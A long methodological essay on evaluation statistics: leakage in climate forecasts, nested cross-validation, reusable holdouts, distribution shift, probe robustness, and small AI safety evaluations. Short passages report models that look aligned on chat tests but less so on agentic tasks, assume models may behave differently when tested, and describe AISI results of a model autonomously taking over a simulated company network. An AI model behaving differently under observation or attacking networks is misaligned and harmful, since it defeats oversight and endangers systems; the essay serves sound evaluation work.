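When the mean does change, subtracting the wrong average matters much more. Climate models drift towards their own average climate during a forecast, so forecasters subtract the model's average for each calendar month and lead time. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, compared two ways of calculating these averages for nine models that predict sea-surface temperature in the tropical Pacific. One used data from 1982–1998, before the test period. The other used data from the test period, which began in 1999, and so relied on information that no real forecaster would have had.

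For forecasts six months ahead, the correction that used the test period came closer to the observed temperature than the one that did not in about 80% of comparisons for four of the models. It was also closer more often for all but one of the other models, though by smaller margins. In one model, the correction made without the test period left forecasts about 1 °C too warm on average, twice the 0.5 °C departure that defines an El Niño event.

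Forecasting guidelines often recommend leaving a forecast out of the data used to calculate its correction. Risbey and colleagues tried leaving out windows of one to seven years, but it made almost no difference. The remaining years came from the test period, so the correction still reflected how the models' biases had changed since 1998. Leaving out neighbouring years removes leakage caused by short-range dependence, but here the leakage came from the drift in the biases.

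The leak also changed which models looked best. Two models ranked among the most skilful with the test-period correction but among the least skilful with the leak-free one. Treating every model the same way therefore does not make the comparison fair. With the leak-free correction, the climate models were generally no better than a simple regression on the current temperature.

The right correction depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. Correcting with test-period data indicates how skilful the models could be if their biases stopped changing, which is useful to their developers. A farmer acting on the next forecast needs a score corrected without that data. Using averages from 1982–1998 may slightly understate the models' skill in practice, because a real forecaster could update the averages every year, which improved the scores.

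### Tuning inside each training set

Nested cross-validation, in the usual sense of the name, keeps all these choices away from the data that produce the final score. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into outer folds, using whole clusters or blocks with gaps where the data are dependent.
2. Set one outer fold aside. On the remaining data, run a complete inner cross-validation for every candidate setting, with the same kind of folds and gaps. Repeat any screening, normalisation or bias correction within each inner training set.
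3. Choose the setting with the best inner score and refit the model with it on all the data outside the outer fold.
4. Score that model once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.
6. To build the final model, run the inner procedure on the whole dataset.

Nested cross-validation estimates the average error of the procedure, including its tuning. Tuning may select different settings in different outer folds, so the score doesn't estimate the error of any one setting. If the selected settings differ widely, the data probably contain too little information to show which is best.

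The amount of computation is often manageable. With 20 settings, five outer folds and four inner folds, the estimate takes 405 fits. The loss of training data is a bigger problem. If the team with the probe puts eight conversations in each fold, the outer fits train on 32 of the 40 conversations and the inner fits on 24. If it leaves out whole templates, the outer fits train on three templates and the inner fits on only two.

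Gaps reduce the training data even further. In the earlier example of 100 points in five folds with gaps of 10, testing on the middle fold left 60 points for training, 30 at each end of the record. Dividing those into six inner blocks of 10, again with gaps of 10, leaves 30 or 40 points for each inner fit. A penalty or model size that suits 30 points may not suit the final model, which will be trained on all 100.

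Li's limit applies twice when testing only on later data. If the outer tests cover the last half of the 100-point record, the first outer fit uses 50 points, and if its inner tests cover the last half of those, the first inner fit uses 25.

Nesting isn't always worthwhile. With three candidates whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, the selection bias is only about a quarter of a standard error. An evaluator with 20 winters of data would probably do better to compare a few settings chosen in advance, and report how many, than to tune on a fraction of the record.

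### A good estimate and a good choice

Nested cross-validation aims to give a fair score to whichever model the procedure chooses, but that score doesn't show whether the procedure chose the right one. A method can rank the candidates correctly while overstating all their errors by the same amount, and unbiased error estimates can still often lead it to pick the wrong model.

*Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation* (2012) distinguishes selecting the model that predicts best from identifying the smallest true model, and notes that no method can in general achieve both. Suppose 100 independent training values come from a distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 1. Model A falsely assumes the mean is zero and always predicts zero. Model B correctly allows for a nonzero mean and predicts the average of the training values. The expected squared error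 on a new value is 1.0025 for A and 1.01 for B, so the false model predicts better.

Shao proved in 1993 that leave-one-out is inconsistent for selecting among linear models. That is, its chance of selecting the best one doesn't approach 1 as the data grow. The same two models show why. Averaged over every way of leaving out k of n values, B's squared error minus A's is exactly

s² × [1/n + 1/(n − k)] − (sample mean)²,

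where s² is the sample variance. B therefore wins when t² exceeds 1 + n/(n − k), where t² = n × (sample mean)²/s² is the square of the usual test statistic for a mean.

With leave-one-out, the threshold for t² is about 2. If the true mean is zero, t² exceeds 2 about 16% of the time, however many values there are. More data don't lower this rate because the expected difference between the two models' errors, about σ²/n, shrinks as fast as the standard deviation of the estimated difference, about 1.4σ²/n. *More limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations* (2020) makes this point.

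Leaving out more values raises the threshold. The table gives the chance of a wrong choice with 100 independent Gaussian values.

| Values left out (k) | B wins if t² exceeds | True mean 0, chooses B | True mean 0.3 standard deviations, chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 16% | 6% |
| 50 | 3 | 9% | 10% |
| 90 | 11 | 0.1% | 62% |

The first kind of mistake disappears only if n/(n − k) grows without limit, so almost all of the data must go into testing. The second kind disappears only if the training set also keeps growing. These are Shao's two conditions, and a training set of √n cases would meet both. The table shows how badly such a split can work in a small sample. *Asymptotics of K-Fold Cross Validation* reports later work by Yang in which ordinary proportions of training and test data are enough, provided at least one candidate learns more slowly than a simple regression.

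Another remedy, which Lei describes for independent data, is to keep every model whose cross-validated error is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest and pick the simplest. In classical problems such as choosing the predictors in a linear regression, this method can be consistent where ordinary K-fold cross-validation is not.

### Is hv-block consistent?

Autocorrelation makes leave-one-out choose the wrong model more often. In a long first-order autoregression with φ = 0.8 and a true mean of zero, the sample mean has nine times the variance it would have with independent data, so leave-one-out wrongly prefers B about 64% of the time. Leaving a long enough gap on each side of the test point, as h-block does, brings this rate back to about 16%. The rate can't go lower because h-block still tests one point at a time and trains on nearly everything else.

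Racine concluded in 2000 that h-block cross-validation is inconsistent for the same reason as leave-one-out, and proposed hv-block, which tests on a longer run of points. Racine claimed that hv-block is consistent for stationary data in general, provided the test block becomes much larger than the training set as the record grows, and found in simulations that it chose models better than h-block in large samples.

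Racine relied on Shao's proof instead of giving a new one. That proof covers test sets that form a balanced incomplete block design, in which every point appears in the same number of test sets and so does every pair of points. Zheng's *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* showed in 2019 that hv-block doesn't have this property. With 10 points and v = 1, there are eight test blocks of three points each, so each point would have to appear 24/10 = 2.4 times, which is impossible. The first point appears once and the middle points three times, and distant points never appear together.

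This means only that nobody has proved hv-block is consistent, though it may still be. Zheng checked 64 later papers that cited Racine and found that 10 repeated the mistake and none of the others pointed it out.

The question still seems to be open. A working paper by Lusompa (2025), *Regression Model Selection Under General Conditions*, comes closest to settling it. It offers a proof that leave-one-out and h-block cross-validation are asymptotically optimal for many kinds of dependent data. "Optimal" here means that, as the sample grows, the ratio of the selected model's squared distance from the true conditional mean to the smallest such distance among the candidates approaches 1.

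That does not contradict Racine, because the proof assumes that at most one candidate is true. In the example with a mean of zero, A and B are both true, since B can also represent a mean of zero. Lusompa acknowledges that with several true candidates the method may not choose the simplest one, which is the failure Shao identified. The proof also requires the omitted stretch to become negligible relative to the record, whereas Racine's test blocks must take up nearly all of it. It also seems incomplete where several candidates approach the truth together, since it shows that the noise terms vanish but not that they vanish faster than the differences between candidates.

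People use related methods because simulations support them. *Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices from Temporally Dependent Observations* (2014) introduced a form of cross-validation with gaps, modelled on hv-block cross-validation, and described its theoretical justification as an open question. *On tail-robust autocovariance matrix estimation for high-dimensional and potentially nonstationary time series* (2026) adapts that method and again supports it with numerical studies.

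This is probably acceptable for an evaluator with few data. Lusompa argues that a criterion's consistency is little guide to how it performs on finite samples, and cites a simulation in which an inconsistent criterion found the true model more often than two consistent ones. Similarly, in the table above, leaving out 90 of 100 values missed a real effect most of the time.

### Revising after every result

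Developers usually look at a test score, change the model and test again, so each version depends on the earlier results. This can overfit the test set much faster than picking the best model from a list fixed in advance.

A developer tests each of the same 50 random classifiers on the 100 cases, reverses the answers of those that score below 50%, and lets all 50 vote. After the reversals, the classifiers are right on about 54% of the test cases on average. The majority vote is right on about 71%, compared with 61% for picking the best classifier. On new cases, the vote is still no better than chance.

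*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives general error rates. When an analyst uses n cases to answer q questions, the error grows like √(ln(q)/n) if the questions are fixed in advance, but can grow like √(q/n) if each question depends on earlier answers.

The safest solution is to use fresh data for every question. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) gives a formula for how much data this requires. Answering 50 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the answers are that accurate, takes about 380 independent cases per question, or 19,000 in total. If the questions were fixed in advance, the same 380 cases could answer all of them. When data arrive over time, the analyst may also have to wait for the next batch, which takes a year for someone forecasting winters.

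### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to reuse one test set safely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the holdout data:

1. The developer can use the training data freely and submits each new model to the algorithm.
2. The algorithm compares the model's average score on the training data with its average score on the holdout.
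3. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the comparison itself.
5. When the budget runs out, the developer needs a new holdout.

The developer therefore pays mainly for models that overfit the training data. With q questions, a budget of B, a permitted error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the holdout needs a number of independent cases of the order of

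[ln(q/δ)/ε²] × √(B × ln(ln(q/δ)/ε)),

or ln(q/δ)/ε² multiplied by B, if that is smaller. For 50 questions, a budget of 10, an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 4,500 cases before multiplying by a constant. A budget of one still requires about 700.

The constants in these guarantees matter a great deal. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) notes that earlier guarantees were no better than using fresh data for each question unless the dataset was enormous, although its own proof lowers the required size considerably. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) also finds that even its improved bounds need extremely large samples. It adds that the bounds protect against an analyst who is deliberately trying to overfit, so they are probably far too pessimistic about ordinary developers.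 The danger for an honest team is therefore smaller than the theory allows, but a test set of 100 cases can't show how much smaller.

These guarantees also assume independent cases. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer, 2022) extended some of them to data with only certain kinds of dependence, and gave an example that shows the limit of this result. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) still described the correlated case as far less well understood than the independent case.

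Limiting access to a small or dependent test set is more realistic than relying on an algorithm. A team can develop against one set of conversations, keep a second set unseen, and test on it once when the model is final. If the result leads to another revision, the second set becomes development data and the team has to write a third.

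## When deployment differs from the data held out

The team with the probe learns nothing about other kinds of conversation from a second, unseen set if the same people wrote it from the same four templates. Every guarantee so far, whether for leave-k-out, gaps or confidence intervals, applies to the distribution that produced the data, not the one in deployment.

### How far the error can move

If the loss lies between 0 and M, then

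|deployment error − test error| ≤ M × total variation distance.

This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event between test and deployment, as in the definition of the mixing coefficient. The bound holds because the expected loss is the integral, over t from 0 to M, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Each of these probabilities differs between test and deployment by at most the distance, so the expected loss differs by at most M times the distance.

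Test data alone isn't enough to estimate this distance, because a sample of test cases looks the same whatever deployment will be like. Unlabelled inputs from deployment can give a lower bound on the distance, but not an upper bound. If a classifier flags 70% of deployment inputs but only 20% of test inputs, the distance is at least 0.5. If none of the classifiers tried separates the two sets, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might separate them, or the same input might have different correct labels in test and deployment.

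Suppose 5% of the inputs in deployment are of a kind that never occurs in the test, and the model fails on 40% of them. The other 95% are distributed exactly as in the test, where the model fails at rate e. The overall failure rate is then 0.95e + 0.02, so it rises by 2 points if e is zero and by 1.5 points if e is 10%. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is 0.05, so the bound allows a rise of 5 points, which would occur only if the model failed on every input of the new kind and on none of the others.

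Suppose a model has no failures on 100,000 independent cases from the test distribution. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate for such cases is then 0.003%, but its failure rate in deployment would still be about 2%, more than 600 times as high.

A modest random sample from deployment would be far more useful. The evaluator needs 59 independent inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the new kind, and 149 for the same chance of seeing at least one failure. Sampling from deployment requires someone who can label the inputs and a system that is already in use or on trial.

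### Reweighting the cases in hand

Importance weighting corrects a test score when deployment contains the same kinds of case as the test data but in different proportions. The evaluator multiplies each test loss by the probability of that kind of case in deployment divided by its probability in the test data, then averages the results.

In the earlier example, the probe has error rates of 4%, 6%, 10% and 20% on the four templates. Each template supplies a quarter of the test, so the average is 10%. If the shares in deployment are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4, and the weighted error rate is 15%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the conversations' error rates are independent and equally variable, the 40 weighted conversations give about the same precision as 24 equally weighted ones.

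The method assumes that every kind of case in deployment also occurs in the test, and that the error rate within each kind is the same in deployment and in the test. Weighting can't account for a kind that is missing from the test. In the example with the unseen 5%, weighting would leave the test score unchanged.

When inputs don't fall into a few distinct kinds, as is usually the case, the evaluator can train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs, then weight each test input by the estimated odds that it came from deployment. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and a test input's estimated probability of coming from deployment is 75%, its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This works under covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs has changed but the relationship between inputs and labels has not.

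If only the frequencies of the labels have changed, the evaluator can weight by label instead. Suppose half of the test answers are deceptive, and the probe misses 10% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Then nine in ten flagged test answers are deceptive. If only 1% of answers in deployment are deceptive, the probe's overall error rate is still 10%, but only about one in twelve flagged answers is deceptive. Neither kind of weighting is valid when the relationship between inputs and labels changes.

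A rough limit on how much the mix of cases changes is sometimes enough to bound the deployment error. If no kind of case is more than W times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment error is at most W times the test error. With a test error of 0.1% and W = 5, the deployment error can't exceed 0.5%. For rare failures, this bound is much tighter than the total variation bound, but someone has to justify the value of W.

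### Reporting the worst group

An evaluator who knows the groups but not their future proportions can report the highest error rate of any group. The probe's error rate in deployment can't exceed 20% for any mixture of the four templates. This again assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same and that no new groups appear.

The worst measured score also tends to be worse than that group's true score, for the same reason that the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is. If all four templates had a true error rate of 10%, the highest of the four measured rates would average about 15.5%, assuming that turns within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3 and that conversations are independent. With many small groups, which one scores worst may be mostly due to noise.

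### Leaving out whole sources

Of the three remedies, only leaving out a whole template, dataset or site is meant to measure performance on new kinds of cases. As with leaving out whole conversations, the estimate is unbiased if the available sources and those in deployment are independent draws from the same population.

A company nearly meets this assumption if it picks ten of its factories by lottery, tests a sensor there and then installs it in the others. The team with the probe doesn't meet it, because one group of people thought of all its template scenarios, while users bring their own purposes and some may be trying to avoid detection. Leaving out one template at a time therefore estimates the error only for new templates written by the same team.

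Testing on only a few sources leaves a lot of uncertainty even when the assumption holds. Suppose the team tests a finished probe on four templates not used in its training, and deployment adds a fifth from the same population. By symmetry, each of the five is equally likely to have the highest error rate, so the new one has a one in five chance of being worse than all four tested. The team would need to test 19 templates to reduce that chance to 5%.

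A large drop in the score when a source is left out is good evidence that the model depends on features of its sources. If the score doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't depend on them, because the sources may share features that the deployment data lacks.

### Uncertainty probes on unfamiliar datasets

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested how much a left-out dataset reveals about larger shifts. They studied probes that predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer is reliable. Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test datasets and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed and changes where the training examples come from:

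1. the same dataset as the test cases;
2. a range of other datasets, from the same task and from others, with the test dataset left out;
3. a single other dataset for the same task;
4. several datasets for a different task;
5. a single dataset for a different task.

The tasks were answering questions and summarising texts. To score a probe, Stacey and colleagues discarded answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rated least reliable, and tracked the average quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the probe did as well as a perfect ranking, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers.

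| Method | Same dataset | Dataset left out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention-based probe | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Hybrid (HUQ-SATMD) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
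| Answer probability, no probe | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last row uses only the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. This method needs no training, so changing the training data can't affect it. The hybrid combines that probability with a probe.

Leaving out a dataset gave some warning about the middle-layer probe, although its score was still well above those in the harder settings. The same test gave no warning about the hybrid. An evaluator who ran only this test would have concluded that the hybrid was robust and the best method in the table, but it did worse than chance when trained on a single dataset from the same task.

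With long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.03 when its own dataset was left out. The size of such drops depends partly on how the evaluator measures correctness. When the evaluator used a language model to judge the answers, rather than an automatic measure of factual consistency, the score fell only from 0.33 to 0.14.

In-distribution scores were also a poor guide to design choices. In a smaller comparison averaged over Llama and a second model, Gemma-2-9B, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 in distribution and last-layer probes scored 0.52, but after training on a different task they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Probes that averaged the activations over the whole response scored almost the same in distribution as probes that used the last token (0.58 and 0.57), but after training on a different task they scored 0.25 and 0.09.

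Stacey and colleagues found that simple linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between activations and correctness had apparently changed between datasets, a kind of change that importance weighting can't correct.

They also tried a fallback that relies on the probe for familiar inputs and gives more weight to the answer probability as inputs get further from the training data. On Llama's short answers it scored 0.66 in distribution, 0.61 with the dataset left out and 0.57 in the other three settings, the same as using no probe. On long answers, the answer probability was itself no better than chance, so the fallback scored close to zero under every shift.

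The five settings can't be ranked cleanly by difficulty. The middle-layer probe did better when trained on several datasets from another task than on one dataset from the same task, so variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity to the test data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes in variety, answer length, subject and difficulty, so an evaluator can't use the results to tell how much performance a given probe will lose from a given change.

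In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related gap in the behaviour of language models themselves. Models given safety training on chat-like prompts looked aligned on chat-like tests but less so on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps. Testing on a random held-out share of the chat prompts would have shown only the favourable result.

### A new phone, a new person and 34 months

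Platte and colleagues trained models to locate a smartphone in a historic silver mine and tested them under several kinds of shift in turn. They compared 112 configurations, training each under three different splits. For each of 95 combinations of place and walking direction, they calculated the fraction of the model's predictions of that combination that were correct. The score is the average of these fractions.

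| Split | Median precision | Median drop from the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.992 | – |
| New phone | 0.797 | 0.14 |
| New person and new phone | 0.532 | 0.41 |

(The drops are medians of paired differences, so they don't equal the differences between the medians.)

Shift accounts for only part of these drops, because the random split also leaks test data into training. The models read windows of up to 700 consecutive measurements, and two windows of that length that start one measurement apart share 99.86% of their data. When the spacing between windows rose from 2 measurements to 100, the random-split score fell by a median of 0.26, although the wider spacing also left less training data. Testing on whole walks left out of training, while training on other walks by the same person with the same phone, would have separated leakage from shift.

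The new-phone test may also be too easy. In this mine, the phones travelled together in one bracket, so a held-out phone could record the same walk at the same time as the phones used for training. A replacement phone would record on another day.

The random split did not help choose a configuration for a new phone or a new person. Sixteen of the 112 configurations used only the total strength of the magnetic field and failed under every split. Among the other 96, random-split scores had a rank correlation of −0.05 with new-phone scores and −0.11 with new-person scores. The rank correlation between new-phone and new-person scores was 0.82.

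One reason was the phone's orientation. Adding it to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by a median of 0.17 under the random split, but lowered it by 0.09 on a new phone and 0.05 with a new person. In a second mine, the gain under the random split was only 0.01, and the losses were 0.20 on a new phone and 0.17 with a new person. Orientation probably helped the models recognise a particular recording rather than a place.

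Thirty-four months later, Platte and colleagues tested the unchanged models on a phone that had not existed during training, carried by the person whose data they had held out. For models that used the three field components, median precision fell from 0.66 in the original test with a new person to 0.42 on the 42 combinations of place and direction that were still accessible. Up to 23 points of the loss could come from real changes in the magnetic signals. Some of the loss probably comes from the location markers, which had been removed and which the team had to reconstruct.

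Leaving out a person and a phone therefore didn't show the evaluators how time would affect performance. The stricter splits gave more realistic scores, but they didn't produce clearly better models. In the matched configurations, median precision after 34 months was 0.333 for models trained under the random split, 0.342 for the new-phone split and 0.343 for the new-person split.

The later test also showed that a shift can make a score misleading. One group of models had a median precision of 0.355 on the accessible combinations, slightly better than another group's 0.340. But the first group placed 41% of its predictions in parts of the mine that nobody had visited, compared with 12% for the second. Those errors didn't lower its precision on the accessible combinations, but its overall accuracy was 23%, compared with 31% for the second group.

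Platte and colleagues note that data from two people per mine show that a change of person matters but don't represent a population of people. The silver mine's held-out test used only one person's data. Even if that person were drawn at random from all future users, the next user would have an even chance of getting worse results.

### Bias-corrected climate simulations

Sometimes a held-out period gives almost no information about the property that matters. Maraun and Widmann (2018) show this for long simulations of climate change in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*. Such a simulation has the same greenhouse gas levels and other external influences as the real world, but its own sequence of weather and slow natural oscillations. Researchers often correct the simulation's average to match observations from one period, then check the corrected average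 against observations from another.

In an invented example, simulated summer rainfall averages 3.0 mm a day in the first period and 3.3 in the second, while observed rainfall averages 2.5 and then 2.3. The correction subtracts the first-period bias of 0.5, giving 2.8 for the second period, which is 0.5 too high. In general,

remaining bias = simulated change − observed change.

The original bias cancels out, so the check compares only the simulated and observed changes between the two periods. Over a few decades, much of the difference between these changes can come from natural variability. If the four averages (simulated and observed, in each period) vary independently with a standard deviation of s, the remaining bias has a standard deviation of 2s even for a perfect climate model.

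Maraun and Widmann illustrate the possible outcomes with one climate model, calibrating on 1956–1980 and checking on 1981–2005. Two of their corrections are deliberately absurd, because they adjust rainfall simulated in one part of the world to match observations in another.

| Simulated rainfall | Observed rainfall | Sensible correction? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Børgefjell, Norway | Same place | Yes | Passes |
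| Bodø, Norway | Same place | Yes | Fails |
| Maputo area, Mozambique | Norwegian–Finnish border | No | Passes |
| Belém, Brazil | Northern Portugal | No | Fails |

They chose these places to show that all four outcomes can happen, so the table doesn't measure how often each one does. Natural variability is also a smaller problem for temperature than for rainfall, and they expect a few decades to be enough in parts of the tropics, where the main oscillations last only years.

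Full cross-validation makes the check even less informative. In the invented example, calibrating on the second period and testing on the first gives a remaining bias of −0.5, which cancels the +0.5 from the reverse split. With folds of equal length, the average remaining bias is always zero, however good the correction is.

Maraun and Widmann don't object to cross-validating seasonal forecasts, because a forecast is meant to match the actual weather of a particular season. For climate projections, they recommend checking features that the correction didn't adjust and whether the model simulates the relevant physical processes realistically. This replaces an assumption about similar periods with one about mechanisms, which seems more reasonable for a future climate with no observations yet.

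### Evaluating a model without fresh test cases

For large language models, even the test distribution can be hard to sample properly, because the training data may already include the test questions. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can still learn in that case. The developer and the evaluator have the same n labelled examples, and the evaluator sees the model's answers only on those examples. The evaluator's estimate has to be accurate for every possible model, including one that has memorised the examples.

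Talwar proves that an evaluator can accurately estimate every model's error rate from a sample only if a small set of distinct inputs makes up nearly all of the distribution. The proof compares two models that answer every example in the sample correctly. On all other inputs, one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator can't tell them apart and must give both the same estimate, although their true error rates differ by the probability that a new input is absent from the sample. The estimate must therefore be wrong by at least half that probability for one of the models. If 90% of new questions would be absent from a benchmark, the estimate for one model is off by at least 45 percentage points.

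The probe's conversations are in this position because practically every real conversation is different. Other tasks have inputs that recur constantly. Talwar gives the example of a transit company's chatbot, which many users will ask about the price of a monthly pass. The company needs to know whether the chatbot answers correctly, whether or not the question was in the training data. Similarly, in one large collection of Reddit text, 10,000 words account for nearly 93% of all word occurrences, so a word list of moderate length could test a system that reads English aloud.

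Evaluation with reused examples can still require a large sample. For a yes-or-no task with only 100 possible questions, Talwar's formula gives about 158,000 examples as enough to estimate the error rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, compared with 185 fresh ones. The evaluator sees every common question long before that, but still has to estimate how common each question is, since the model's mistakes could fall on exactly those questions that are rarer in the sample than in reality. The constants in the formula may be loose, but Talwar shows that the required number of examples must grow with the number of distinct inputs in the worst case.

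Talwar describes a method that uses the sample to estimate how concentrated the distribution is, so an evaluator doesn't need to know this in advance. The method gives upper and lower limits that are valid for any distribution, but they are too wide to be useful if most inputs are new.

Fresh unlabelled inputs can help if we can query the model on them and the correct labels follow a known type of rule. Suppose each input is a string of zeros and ones, and its label records whether the number of ones in certain unknown positions is odd. For any input x and any string r of the same length, flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one gives a third string. The labels of r and the third string together determine the label of x.

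The evaluator can therefore work out what the model's answers elsewhere imply about x without asking about x directly. Talwar calls on such procedures, known as self-correctors, for two checks:

1. Compare the implied answers with the known labels on the old examples. Memorising those examples doesn't help the model, because the queries are about other inputs.
2. Compare the implied answers with the model's direct answers on fresh inputs, to see how far the model departs from the rule it seems to follow.

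The evaluator still needs enough labelled examples to determine the correct rule. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether an answer is deceptive, so the method doesn't yet apply to the probe. Talwar compares the method to the simpler practice of shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions to see whether a model's accuracy falls.

The impossibility result concerns the worst case, and Talwar acknowledges that its proof uses a very adversarial developer. Real models usually generalise to some extent. Talwar cites work on image classifiers that were noticeably less accurate on fresh images than on long-used benchmarks but kept largely the same ranking. The fresh images were collected in much the same way as the originals, which may explain why the ranking changed less than it did in the mine.

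Talwar's framework also assumes that the distribution stays fixed. If it changes, having few distinct inputs no longer guarantees that evaluation is possible. Two models can agree on every input the test distribution could produce and still differ on the 5% that appear only in deployment. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs inputs of that kind or knowledge of how the models work.

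## Judging a small safety evaluation set

Safety evaluations are often small because each case takes a lot of work to build, run and check. Their error estimates rest on the four assumptions discussed so far: the cases are independent, the distribution is stable, nobody has reused the test cases, and the test inputs resemble those in deployment. Testing a language model adds a fifth assumption, that the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Published evaluations meet these assumptions to very different degrees.

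### Ten attempts at one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

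The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% intervals for the two success rates run from 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%. Intervals can overlap even when the rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. If the checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a split at least as uneven as three and six would happen 37% of the time. The two counts are therefore weak evidence of improvement. AISI had other evidence, because the newer checkpoint finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

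Both intervals apply to further attempts on the same network with the same budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Progress was still increasing with budget at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably raise the success rate. A claim about company networks in general would rest on a sample of two ranges, however many attempts AISI makes on each.

An attempt that stalls at one of the 32 steps may never reach the next, so each attempt does not count as 32 observations. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial systems, but the earlier checkpoint stalled in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

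A single genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something at least occasionally. AISI's main conclusion, that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, is a claim of this kind. The small sample matters more for estimating how often the model succeeds, or for concluding from its failures that it can't do the task.

Repeated runs of the same task add little information to a suite of many tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, runs each task six times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a success rate of 50%, two runs of the same task have a correlation of about 0.67. By the design-effect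 formula, six runs are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

AISI also has a suite of separate cyber tasks, of which only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. If these six were a random sample of long tasks, we could be 95% confident only that the model can do at least 61% of such tasks.

Developers' reports often omit the information readers need to count the units. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. In one example, from its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the share of prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful.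 If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of harmful responses in the sample could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

In nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and cases. None of the reports showed how similar related cases were to one another.

### Few tasks where the model is at its limit

METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or longer. According to METR (2026), which introduced this version of the suite, people had timed only five of the 31 tasks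 of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

To get the time horizon, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a horizon of 12 hours, that length is 3 hours if β = 1 and 1.2 hours if β = 0.6.

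When few tasks are near the horizon, results on much shorter tasks can change the horizon estimate. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. When the analyst changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record was now strictly better. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

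METR compared different curves by leave-cluster-out cross-validation, separately for each language model. The clusters were about 80 families of similar tasks.

The version in which all language models share the same slope β predicted best, which suggests that the suite is too small to estimate a separate slope for each model. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope implies a horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12, although several other curves predicted almost as well.

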